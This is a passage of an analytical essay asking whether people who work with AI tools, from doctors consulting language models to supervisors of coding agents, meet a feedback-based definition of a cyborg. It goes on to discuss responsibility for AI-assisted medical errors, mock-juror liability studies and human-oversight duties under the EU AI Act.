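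This counts as feedback even if the model learns nothing permanent, because it computes each answer from the conversation so far, including its own earlier answers and the doctor's objections to them. The loop ends when she closes the conversation, and a program without a memory starts the next one with no record of her objections. She would therefore be a cyborg for perhaps ten minutes at a time, whereas a patient with a pacemaker is one all the time. That is odd, but the definition sets no minimum duration.

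She can also exchange feedback with the model and still fail to meet the criterion. If she asks it ten questions and then copies its final diagnosis without considering it, her own judgement has played no part in the result.

### Flagged claims

Suppose a benefits office's fraud model flags 40 claims overnight. The next morning, an official opens each file, looks at the score and either stops the payment or releases it. Her decision does not change the flag on that claim, so this case fails the criterion for the same reason as the mammogram case.

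Over a year, the office may form a loop with the model. Suppose the office receives 10,000 claims, half from the north of the city and half from the south, and 5% of each half are fraudulent. The model flags northern claims more often, but within each half it picks out fraud no better than chance. The office investigates 400 northern claims and 100 southern ones, and finds 20 frauds in the north and 5 in the south. The developer then retrains the model on these records, treating every uninvestigated claim as honest. In those records, fraud appears four times as common in the north, at 0.4% of claims compared with 0.1%. If the new model divides the next 500 investigations in the same proportion, the office will again find 20 frauds in the north and 5 in the south.

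In general, if the north gets a share *s* of the investigations, it will also have a share *s* of the confirmed frauds, because the true rates are equal. The results would therefore seem to justify any starting share. The factor *g* used earlier for feedback loops is 1 here, so the original bias neither shrinks nor grows. The developer could avoid the mistake by counting frauds per investigated claim, which gives 5% in both halves.

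This loop probably does not make the official a cyborg. If she is one of 50 officials who decide equal numbers of claims, she supplies 2% of the records, and the model would hardly change if she decided hers differently. The loop connects the model to the office as a whole, which is not an organism.

### Directing the camera

A military analyst might watch video from a drone while software marks possible vehicles. If someone else decides where the drone flies, she is in the same position as the radiologist. But if she can send the drone back for a closer look, a mark changes where she points the camera, which changes the images the software receives next. The software may then drop the mark or assign it higher confidence. This arrangement passes the two-way test within minutes, although she responds to the software through new images instead of words.

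Feedback can occur even if the software processes each image with no record of earlier ones. A simple thermostat has no memory either, but its earlier action still affects its next reading by changing the temperature of the room.

Such a loop can also mislead her. If she looks closely only where the software has marked something, she will find vehicles mainly in those places. None of the trials described earlier covers this work, so they don't show whether she finds more vehicles overall with the software than she would alone.

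### Supervising agents

AI agents can now finish long tasks without help. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, measures this by a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. They estimate that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

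A programmer working on a 27-hour task with a colleague would probably talk to him many times before it was finished. An agent that completes such a task alone needs none of those exchanges. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a horizon measures difficulty, not how long the agent runs, and that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete. An agent five times faster would take about five and a half hours, so the programmer could start it in the morning and read the result in the afternoon.

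The exact horizons are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as people usually differ, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon of 27 hours could then be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

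Ordinary work also seems to be harder for agents than METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's measure with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long as the horizons in the companies' figures. Agents have particular difficulty with tasks that require judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and considered none of the results useful, although newer models had come close to an acceptable standard. So agents can complete some long tasks without human input, but far from all.

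People have intervened more often than the horizons might suggest. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the company's coding agent, Claude Code, worked for a median of about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or the user interrupted it. Only about one turn in a thousand lasted longer than 45 minutes. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A typical session had about four prompts from the user, and each prompt led to about ten actions by the agent. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. These figures cover only interactive sessions, not agents that run without a user present.

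Nadi (2026), in *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories*, examined 7,581 sets of code changes proposed by another agent. People did not intervene in 58% of them. When they did, the median was two exchanges, and the agent did most of its work before the first one.

However, a low number of interventions does not prove that a loop is open. A demand pacemaker is in a closed loop even when it sends no pulses because the heart is beating normally. A programmer who watches an agent for an hour without typing is also part of a closed loop if she would have stopped it on seeing a mistake. She is not part of one if she spends that hour at lunch. Both situations could appear in Nadi's data as a set of changes without human intervention.

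Anthropic's figures suggest that many experienced users do monitor Claude Code. New users let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. The agent paused to request clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. These requests can close the feedback loop even when the programmer was not watching.

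The agent also has its own feedback loop, in which it runs a test, reads the error, changes the code and runs the test again. It would be almost useless on long tasks without this feedback, so it meets even the stronger reading of "relies on feedback", which the pacemaker fails. But the feedback comes from the computer, and the encyclopedic definition does not specify where feedback has to come from. A programmer could therefore meet its feedback condition while asleep, because of an agent working overnight. To exclude her, the criterion must also require feedback to pass between the component and the organism, as it does with the pacemaker and the insulin pump.

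Whether agents enhance the programmer's own ability depends partly on which ability we mean. If the agent writes all the code while she is away, she has not become better at writing code, but she may be better at getting software built. The user's knowledge apparently contributes to the result. When Anthropic compared similar sessions, 15% of those by novices had verified success, compared with 28 to 33% of those by users with at least intermediate knowledge of the task. The comparison is rough because Anthropic's classifier inferred expertise from the transcripts.

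### How the verdicts change with the boundary

A feedback loop that is open within a single case can close over a longer period. The next table shows when feedback returns to the software within one case, one shift or a year that includes retraining.

| Arrangement | One case | One shift | One year, with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | Open | Open | Closed through many radiologists |
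| Doctor with a language model | Closed | Closed within each conversation, open between them unless the program has a memory | Closed through many users, if their conversations become training data |
| Claims official | Open | Closed only if her dismissals change later flags | Closed through the whole office |
| Military analyst | Closed if she directs the camera | Closed if she directs the camera | Closed through many analysts |
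| Agent supervisor | Mostly open on a long task | Closed if she reviews the work and gives new instructions | Closed through many users, if their sessions become training data |

All of the feedback loops can close over a year, but by then so many people share them that it is hard to identify the organism. The radiologist's software, for example, might improve because of diagnoses at dozens of hospitals, and her own contribution could be negligible. So no choice of boundary clearly makes all five cyborgs.

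The agent supervisor is an exception to this pattern, because a longer period can strengthen her own loop with the software. Suppose she reads the agent's report each morning and changes its instructions. They exchange almost no feedback during a single night's task, but the loop runs about 20 times over a project of 20 working days. Whether the feedback is "ongoing" in Palermos's sense depends on whether we consider the night or the project.

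A single decision seems the best default boundary, because the fifth condition concerns an ability that the person uses when making that decision. Someone who chose the boundary after seeing the verdicts could classify the supervisor either way.

Of the four definitions, only the encyclopedic one distinguishes the conversation from the score. Like the doctor with the sepsis alert, all five arrangements fail the 1960 definition and Barfield's, though a doctor who used a language model through smart glasses might meet Barfield's. All five meet the cultural definition.

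### Thermostats and employees

Even so, the criterion may include too much. Suppose a homeowner feels cold and turns up her thermostat, then turns it down when the house gets too hot. She and the thermostat each affect what the other does. The device is artificial, relies on feedback and keeps her warmer than she would be without it, so on the widest reading of "integrated", she is a cyborg. She even partly fits the original idea, because maintaining body temperature is a homeostatic function, although she adjusts the dial consciously.

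Schrills and Franke give a similar example, in which a technician controls an industrial oven by reading the thermometer, comparing the temperature with a target and adjusting the fuel. An automatic controller can do the same, which they use to show that we can describe people and machines in the same terms. But because this description fits so many pairs, we cannot use it to determine which of them are cyborgs.

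We could exclude the homeowner by requiring frequent exchanges during the task. If her thermostat switches the heating on or off 20 times a day and she touches the dial twice a month, it acts about 300 times per adjustment. This requirement would also exclude the programmer with an overnight agent but keep the doctor who exchanges messages with a chatbot every 30 seconds. It would still include a homeowner who adjusted the dial every few minutes, but perhaps we should accept her as a cyborg, as Clynes accepted the person on a bicycle.

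The comparison with an employee is harder to answer. A manager asks an analyst for a report, questions one of his figures, gets a revised version and makes a better decision. This closely resembles the doctor's exchange with the model. The criterion excludes it because the analyst is not artificial, so strictly speaking the objection fails. But suppose the manager has only ever dealt with the analyst by message, and the company replaces him with a language model that writes exactly what he would have written. The criterion would then make her a cyborg, even though she would notice no difference.

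A defender could reply that this is simply what "cyborg" means. If surgeons replace the heart's natural pacemaker with an artificial one, the patient becomes a cyborg even if his heart beats exactly as before. That seems right about the word, but it means that meeting the criterion is not evidence that a doctor and a model form a single thinker. If feedback and better decisions were enough for that, the manager and her human analyst would be a single thinker too. What matters here is whether the pair is an extended agent or a collective agent, which depends on how autonomous the other party is, whatever it is made of.

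### Categories from engineering and the study of work

Supervisory control, an older engineering category that Thomas Sheridan did much to develop, is more informative than "cyborg" for the programmer with her agents. In this arrangement, a person sets goals for a machine and checks on it from time to time while the machine runs its own closed loop. Schrills and Franke cite Sheridan's definition of automation as a system that senses, decides and acts. Both a thermostat and an agent that tests and corrects its own code fit this definition well.

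This category directs attention to how much one person can supervise. Suppose each agent works for *N* minutes before it needs checking, and a check takes *I* minutes. If no agent is to wait, one person can supervise at most

1 + *N*/*I*

agents. If they work for 45 minutes and each check takes 5, she can supervise ten. If they stop after 45 seconds, the median in Anthropic's data, and a check takes a minute, she cannot keep even two of them busy. Research on automation also leads us to expect that she will find it harder to take over after a long period of merely monitoring, which Schrills and Franke call the "out-of-the-loop performance problem". Calling her a cyborg predicts neither of these things.

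Erik Hollnagel and David Woods use the term "joint cognitive system" for people and machines that together control some process. They draw the system's boundary according to the purpose of the analysis, so they do not have to decide whether the machine is part of a person. A joint system can contain several people, so it can include both the manager and her employee.

The category mainly concerns whether the whole system stays in control when conditions change. In an example from Schrills and Franke, an algorithm in emergency care uses health data to predict the resources a patient will need, while the staff know that he does not speak the local language and will need more. The algorithm and the staff could each work as intended, and the hospital could still plan badly if nobody combined the two pieces of information. The category also suggests that control will get worse when people have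 too little time, but the experiment that put pathologists under time pressure gives this only mixed support.

Schrills and Franke's account of coupled control loops is close to this approach. Using it, we would look for missing information and conflicting goals in the claims office, whether or not any official counted as a cyborg.

In *Beyond cyborgs*, Cabitza, Natali and colleagues (2025) object that the idea of one organism with a prosthesis leaves out who built the device, what keeps it working and what people use it for. Their "cybork" is the shared work that a network of people and machines carries out. This concept suits the claims office, which as a whole has a feedback loop with the model, although no single official has much of one.

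The cybork idea suggests that the same software will work differently in two offices with different routines. One office might investigate a random sample of claims and discover that the model is biased towards the north, while the other investigates only the claims the model flags. Cabitza and colleagues also draw on Heidegger's observation that a craftsman does not notice his hammer until something goes wrong with it. Officials might likewise notice how much they depend on the model only when it breaks down.

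But Cabitza and colleagues see no point in asking whether the human or the technical part is more important, and they think people and tools are always entangled in use. We therefore can't use their category to distinguish the doctor's conversation from the radiologist's score. The category is more useful for designing a workplace than for classifying a person in it.

### Centaurs and cyborgs at work

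In research on consultants, "cyborg" refers to a way of using AI. *Harnessing Abundance* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment that randomly assigned 758 Boston Consulting Group consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and an introduction to writing prompts. On 18 tasks that suited the model, consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work of over 40% higher quality than those without it. On a task that GPT-4 could not do reliably, they were 19% less likely to reach the correct answer.

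The researchers noticed two styles among the successful users. "Centaurs" divided the work between themselves and the AI, while "cyborgs" went back and forth with it throughout. According to *AI and jobs* (2025), both groups handled the model's uneven abilities better than consultants who used it passively. A follow-up by members of the same team added "self-automators", who handed whole tasks to the AI and engaged little with the results.

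The cyborg style fits the feedback criterion fairly well because it involves repeated exchanges during the task. A centaur might give the AI a market table to complete, then write the analysis herself, with little or no feedback. But both styles worked, so a feedback loop alone does not predict who succeeds. The division into styles also predicts that passive users will do worst where the model is unreliable.

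Other writers use the words differently. In the medical training framework mentioned earlier, the cyborg style is the one to avoid. Saghafian and Idan (2024), in *Effective Generative AI*, use "centaur" for a hybrid model that builds human intuition into an algorithm's learning and reasoning. A fraud model that learned from experienced investigators could be a centaur in this sense even if nobody reviewed the cases it flagged.

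Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, compared the accuracy of people with different styles. Participants, some with a language model and some without, forecast events that people were betting real money on in a prediction market. Ming scored them by the average squared error of their forecasts, multiplied by 100, so a perfect forecaster scores 0 and someone who always says 50% scores 25.

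| Forecaster | Participants | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| "Automators", who adopted the model's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| "Validators", who used the model to check their own guess | 9 | 31.7 |
| "Cyborgs", who reasoned back and forth with the model | 9 | 3.8 |
| Models alone, average of four | Not applicable | 5.5 |
| Prediction market | Not applicable | 3.5 |

The cyborgs did better than any of the four models alone and almost as well as the market. They most clearly exchanged feedback with a model, so the result suggests that ongoing feedback can help produce the enhancement the criterion requires.

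The evidence is weak, however. Only nine people were cyborgs, and Ming classified the styles afterwards instead of assigning them. The cyborgs also scored higher on curiosity, intellectual humility and perspective-taking, so they might have done well with any style. The automators' results are also puzzling, because people who actually adopted the models' answers should have been about as accurate as the models.

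Ming's validators did much worse than people without AI, but in Everett and colleagues' trial, performance improved among clinicians who gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. The validators may have treated agreement from the model as confirmation, whereas the clinicians' system drew attention to disagreements. Ming plans a larger replication that will assign interaction styles where feasible, which would help show whether the exchange itself makes people more accurate.

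## Who is responsible for what a coupled pair decides

Suppose a doctor and a language model agree on a diagnosis of pneumonia and miss a blood clot in the patient's lung. Someone should answer for the mistake whether or not the doctor counts as a cyborg. We usually hold a person responsible for an action only if she knew the particular facts surrounding it and had enough control to choose freely among suitable alternatives (Matthias 2004, *The responsibility gap*). A model's advice can weaken both conditions.

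### Control and knowledge

A doctor who accepts wrong advice may know the patient well and still not realise the advice is wrong. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an AI's help. The researchers lowered the AI's reliability in steps from 90% to zero, and the physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only 12.5% volunteered that the AI had got worse, and only 37.5% said so when asked directly. Physicians who formed their own view before seeing the AI's answer did no better overall. In the last block they scored 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first.

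This was a laboratory test of one skill, and 38% of the participants were still in training. The AI also failed more abruptly than most real systems do, but a slower decline would presumably be even harder to notice.

Ignorance excuses a doctor only if it isn't her own fault. If the hospital has told her that a model does badly on pregnant patients and she forgets, she is at least partly to blame for relying on it. If nobody told her, she has a much better excuse.

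Her control may also be weaker than it looks. Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto (2025), in *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability*, imagine a clinic that buys an accurate new system and asks its physicians only to review the output. Since reviewing takes less time than a full assessment, the clinic gives them more patients. They can still reject any recommendation but rarely have time to check whether they should.

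A feedback loop can strengthen the control a person needs to be responsible for a decision while weakening the knowledge she needs. A doctor has more control in a conversation with a model than with a fixed score, but she may mistake her own opinion, repeated back by the model, for independent support.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias starts with ordinary machines, for which the rules are fairly clear. Someone who uses a candle properly and burns down his house is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. Operating instructions transfer control from the manufacturer to the user by describing how the machine will behave.

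A machine that keeps learning after its release disrupts this arrangement. In one of Matthias's examples, an office lift adapts to the building's traffic and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this because the lift had changed its own settings. Matthias concludes that in more and more cases, nobody has enough control over a machine to be justly held responsible for what it does. He calls this the "responsibility gap".

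Matthias also discusses a program that looks for lung cancer in microscope images. Its designers accepted more false alarms to make it very unlikely to miss a cancer. He argues that requiring an expert to check each diagnosis and take responsibility for it would defeat the program's purpose, because it is meant for places without an expert. Hospitals have since found many uses for AI alongside experts. So an expert is often available to take responsibility, but she may not have enough control or knowledge to deserve all of it.

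The argument is also weaker for a model that doesn't learn while in use. Its developer can't predict every answer, but can measure how often the model is wrong and for which patients. A drug company can't predict who will have a bad reaction either, but we still expect it to test the drug and warn people. Matthias accepts that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for failing to advertise the risks. Some philosophers think that AI usually leaves us with too many responsible people rather than too few. The missed clot seems closer to that, since the developer, the hospital and the doctor may all have contributed.

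The gap concerns more than blame. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio (2026), in *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI*, point out that doctors who lose control over a system may also be less able to justify their decisions to patients or meet their own professional standards. The patient with the clot could receive compensation from an insurance fund and still not learn why the doctor had ruled the clot out.

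### The moral crumple zone

People may also blame someone who had little control. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such a person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A "moral crumple zone" instead protects the technological system, at the expense of the nearest human operator.

One of her main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. The operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a newspaper ran a headline blaming the accident mainly on human error. A presidential commission described problems throughout the plant, but still wrote that "except for human failures" the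 accident would have been a minor incident.

Elish agrees that the operators made the accident worse, but she argues that others had as much influence over what happened, including the designers of the control room and the managers who had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. Two famous accidents can't show how often blame is misplaced in this way, but a doctor who works with AI is in a similar position. The doctor makes the last decision before treatment, and the patient has met her and not the developer. Giorgetti and colleagues worry that physicians will become "liability sponges", who bear liability that should fall partly on manufacturers and hospitals. The term comes from earlier work by Elish and Tim Hwang.

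### Devices that change who can be responsible

So far, the doctor has been a responsible person who may have an excuse. Telakivi and colleagues consider whether a device could affect something more basic, namely whether its user is a moral agent at all. They use three conditions for moral agency:

1. She is capable of making free choices.
2. She can deliberate about what she ought to do in light of moral reasons.
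3. She is motivated and able to act on that deliberation.

In three of their imagined cases, a device helps someone meet a condition. Mari's borderline personality disorder is so severe that she can't choose freely without a shirt that improves her impulse control. Riku often upsets people without noticing, and a helmet that recognises emotions lets him take their feelings into account. Lisa is depressed and knows what she ought to do but can't bring herself to begin. A "motivation pump" detects when she is trying to act and releases chemicals that help her do it. Lisa's pump fits the feedback criterion best of the three, since it works much like an insulin pump.

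In three other cases, the device undermines its user. Reko's digital assistant plans his days until his choices come from the device rather than from him. Jari's memory enhancer starts to supply false memories, and he bases moral decisions on them. Sari hands difficult moral decisions to a "moral enhancer" and gradually loses her own motivation to do right. Telakivi and colleagues think it would be unfair to judge these people as before. How far we should excuse them depends partly on whether they chose the device knowing the risks.

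Mari and her shirt together seem to make up a moral agent, while Reko seems to be an agent whose assistant gets in his way. Telakivi and colleagues think we can justify describing them differently, even if each device is equally involved in its user's thinking. If certain capacities make someone a moral agent, then whatever helps provide them belongs to the agent, and whatever suppresses them does not, even if it is part of the person's thinking.

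This is plausible, but if we have to know whether a device supported or undermined someone's agency before we can say whether it is part of her, then calling it part of her can't settle whether she is responsible. Telakivi and colleagues themselves cite Clowes, Smart and Heersmink's view that the main questions about responsibility stay the same however we classify the device.

Their cases also differ from the doctor's because she is a moral agent with or without the model. Telakivi and colleagues distinguish exempting conditions, such as a serious mental disorder, from excusing ones, such as a mistake or coercion. If she had no reason to doubt the model's advice, she has an excuse for this decision but remains responsible for her others.

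### Three ways to allocate one error

We can compare ways of dividing responsibility by adding details to the case of the missed clot. The patient is short of breath three weeks after a knee operation, which makes a clot more likely. The doctor tells the model that she suspects pneumonia and forgets to mention the operation. The developer's tests have shown that the model tends to overlook clots when a user suggests another diagnosis, but the developer has not warned hospitals. The hospital allows six minutes per patient.

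**The model as part of the doctor.** If the pair is an extended agent, the wrong diagnosis is the doctor's own error, as it would be if she had misremembered a textbook. This is fair for the forgotten operation, but it also makes her responsible for a defect that only the developer knew about.

However, even if the model is part of the doctor, she isn't necessarily to blame for everything it does. If a driver faints because his pacemaker has a manufacturing fault, we don't blame him for the crash, although the pacemaker is as much a part of him as any device could be. We don't blame people for every failure of their own brains either. Anyone who holds the doctor fully responsible therefore needs a reason besides the claim that she and the model are one system.

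This allocation also gives the wrong people a reason to be careful. The doctor might check more, or stop using the model even where it helps her patients. The developer, who could correct the defect for every hospital at once, would have little financial reason to do so.

Giorgetti and colleagues regard decision support systems as "co-decision makers". An X-ray machine records the patient's condition and the physician interprets the image, while a decision support system combines the patient's data with medical knowledge to produce a recommendation. Giorgetti and colleagues therefore find it unreasonable to hold the physician solely responsible. A model can't pay compensation or feel guilty, so in practice its share of the responsibility would have to go to the developer and the hospital.

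This seems fairer, but dividing the cost into fixed shares may not give everyone enough reason to act. Suppose errors like this one do $20 million of harm a year. The developer could prevent $10 million of it by spending $3 million on better testing. Hospitals could prevent another $5 million by spending $4 million on longer consultations. Both precautions are worth taking. If the developer pays a share *s* of all the harm, testing saves it money only if

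10*s* > 3

so its share has to be more than 30%. By the same reasoning, the hospitals' share has to be more than 80%. The two shares would add up to more than 100%, so no division of the cost would make both precautions pay for themselves.

If we treat the model as an ordinary tool, each party has its own duties, and nobody needs to decide how much the model contributed. The developer should test the model and disclose its weaknesses, the hospital should choose it carefully and train its staff, and the doctor should use it properly. *Integrating trust into artificial intelligence for medicine* describes liability along these lines. In the example, all three failed in some way, and each would answer for its own failure.

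If each party had to pay in full for the harm its missing precaution would have prevented, both would have a reason to act. The developer could spend $3 million to avoid paying $10 million, and the hospitals could spend $4 million to avoid paying $5 million. But a court would have to estimate how much harm each precaution would have prevented, which might require access to the developer's unpublished tests.

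Treating the model as an ordinary tool also leaves the doctor's duty unclear. A scalpel doesn't suggest where to cut, so her duty to use it properly is fairly clear. If "proper use" of a model means catching all its errors, she has a duty she can't fulfil, and she is back in the moral crumple zone. And if everyone does what they should and the model is still wrong, the patient may have nobody to sue. Matthias notes that society already shares the cost of some accidents through taxes and insurance. Sharing the cost might be the best solution here too.

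On balance, it seems best to assign responsibility according to each party's duties, provided that the duties are realistic. Those duties don't depend on whether the doctor and the model form one system. For example, the developer should have disclosed the defect whether the model is part of the doctor, a partner or a tool.

### The argument over the clinician in the loop

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, BMJ, 2026) argues that the present approach to oversight shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors. In its example, an endocrinologist examines a patient's thyroid lump and judges it a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the tool's output, the patient may receive unnecessary and possibly harmful care. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons and reassure the patient, and she may be liable for a delayed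 diagnosis if the tool was right.

The clinician is free to choose, but agreeing with the AI is easier and safer for her. Toro-Tobon and colleagues think the approach assumes that clinicians who are already short of time and attention can reliably catch the errors of complex systems. In effect, it makes clinicians the final guarantors of those systems' safety.

Some people in the industry agree. In *Clinician in the AI Loop*, Hardian Health, a consultancy that advises makers of medical AI, calls the clinician in the loop a "crutch" that lets manufacturers pass risk to users. It complains that manufacturers often leave it unclear whether clinicians may rely on the output or should first make their own assessment. It wants manufacturers with good enough evidence to state that clinicians can rely on their products. Such a statement could help sales, but it would also make it harder to blame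 a clinician who relied on it.

No direct reply to the BMJ article seems to have appeared, but two physicians, Parsons and Rodman, argue in an essay that clinicians must stay accountable for treatment decisions however accurate AI becomes (summarised in UVA Research News, *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI*, 2026). They think AI can't weigh a patient's circumstances, accept risk or take responsibility for the outcome as a doctor can.

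These positions can be reconciled, because a doctor can answer to her patient for recommending surgery without guaranteeing that the software behind the diagnosis works. Similarly, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), law professor Nicholson Price wants hospitals and regulators to give clinicians clear, limited roles in overseeing AI. In the long term, he wants hospitals and regulators to evaluate AI systems as independent tools that can work without constant supervision.

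The American Medical Association published its own framework in October 2026. Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that the framework divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems, and objects to vendors' indemnification clauses, under which a customer agrees to cover the vendor's losses. These clauses could defeat any of the three allocations, because if a court ordered the developer to pay most of the damages, the hospital would have to reimburse it. The association represents physicians, so it has an interest in limiting their share, but its objection to these clauses is valid regardless of that interest.

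### How mock jurors judge doctors who use AI

In the United States, juries often decide whether a doctor was negligent, so it matters to doctors how ordinary people judge the use of AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment with more than 1,300 participants. In one of its two imaginary cases, a radiologist missed bleeding in a patient's brain and the patient sued.

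Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the case did not mention AI. Half did when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters did when the AI had found it and the radiologist had disagreed. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, calls this increase an "AI penalty". Participants were more lenient toward the radiologist when they had information about the AI's errors. When the radiologist and the AI had both missed the bleed, the share who sided with the patient fell from a half to a third if participants learned how often the AI's negative results were wrong.

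The same team then tested whether the radiologist's workflow affects how often people side with the patient. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, 282 participants read about a radiologist who rejected a correct AI warning of a brain bleed. When he had read the scan only once, after seeing the warning, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient. When he had read it both before and after seeing the warning, 74 of 140 (52.9%) did.

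The patient received the same wrong diagnosis and suffered the same brain damage in both versions. Reading the scan twice may show that the radiologist took care, and may also help him find more bleeds. But in the trial with heart sounds, forming an opinion first did not make physicians more accurate. A hospital could therefore adopt a routine that protects its doctors in court without making patients safer.

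In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) compared people who might decide malpractice cases in the United States and Germany. They recruited 1,202 American and 1,358 German adults, and added 248 German physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. Participants read about a cancer patient who was harmed after her doctor gave her either a standard or a non-standard dose of chemotherapy. The AI had recommended either the dose she received or the other one. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

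| Participants | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Non-standard dose, AI agreed | Non-standard dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American adults | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |

American adults' ratings were 0.42 points higher when the doctor's dose matched the AI's recommendation, whichever dose it was, and 0.29 points higher when the doctor gave the standard dose. When the AI recommended the non-standard dose, the doctor could gain only one of these increases, and accepting or rejecting the advice made no significant difference. The American results replicate those of an experiment with 2,000 adults in Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer's *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021). When the dose was non-standard, the AI's agreement mattered considerably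 to German physicians but hardly at all to German adults.

Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that the law doesn't necessarily discourage doctors from following AI. But they used only one imaginary case, and their participants rated the doctor without hearing witnesses or discussing the case with other jurors.

These results suggest that the endocrinologist with the thyroid patient is legally safer if she agrees with the AI and orders a biopsy, even if she is fairly sure that the lump is harmless. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers behind the radiology experiments, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that radiologists likewise have an incentive not to disagree with AI, and that patients then go through anxiety and unnecessary tests.

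The experiments don't show which of the three allocations jurors have in mind. If the AI were part of the radiologist, rejecting its correct warning would be like noticing the bleed himself and dismissing it. If the AI were a separate contributor, rejecting the warning would be like ignoring a colleague, and if it were a tool, like ignoring an alarm. Jurors could be harsher for any of these reasons. Researchers could learn more by telling some participants that a human colleague had given the same warning, and by letting participants divide the damages among the radiologist, the hospital and the developer.

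## What the classification would change in oversight rules

Oversight rules aim to prevent harm to patients, whereas courts usually decide who is responsible after it has happened. The rules described here depend on matters such as what the software is for, how much weight people give its output, and whether a professional can review the reasons for it. None depends on whether a person and a model form one system, and the main rules in the European Union and the United States do not mention cyborgs. US regulators have a category for devices that rely on feedback, but it covers devices that adjust a patient's treatment automatically, not software that advises a doctor.

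### Human oversight under the AI Act

The AI Act is the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, and its strictest requirements for permitted systems apply to those it classes as high-risk. Article 14 deals with human oversight. In the wording of July 2026, which the European Commission's *Article 14* reproduces, developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. As far as is appropriate, the people who oversee the system must be able to:

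- understand its abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults;
- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output;
- intervene or bring it safely to a halt, for instance with a stop button.

This list doesn't prevent the doctor who uses the software every day from also overseeing it, or require her to form her own opinion before she sees the output. The requirement about automation bias concerns only her awareness of the tendency, not how often she accepts wrong advice. The doctors in the Pakistani trial had taken a 20-hour course on AI, and wrong advice still lowered their scores.

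Under Article 14, if a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, the deployer may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The two-person rule applies however closely those people work with the software.

The European Commission's *Article 26* lists the duties of deployers, such as hospitals. A hospital must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must make sure any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also monitor the system, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and report serious incidents immediately. If it has reason to think the system poses a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must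 inform the authorities and the developer or distributor, and suspend use.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed these duties, partly because the technical standards that developers need were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in one of the Act's annexes, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, these products include medical devices, which will have to comply with both the AI Act and the device laws.

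The postponement can have lasting effects because systems put on the market before the relevant date will be covered only if their design later changes significantly. A private hospital could start using a sepsis model in early 2028 and keep it for ten years without Article 14 applying, as long as the developer did not redesign it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. The same amendment weakened the duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they only have to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge.

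### When a score counts as the decision

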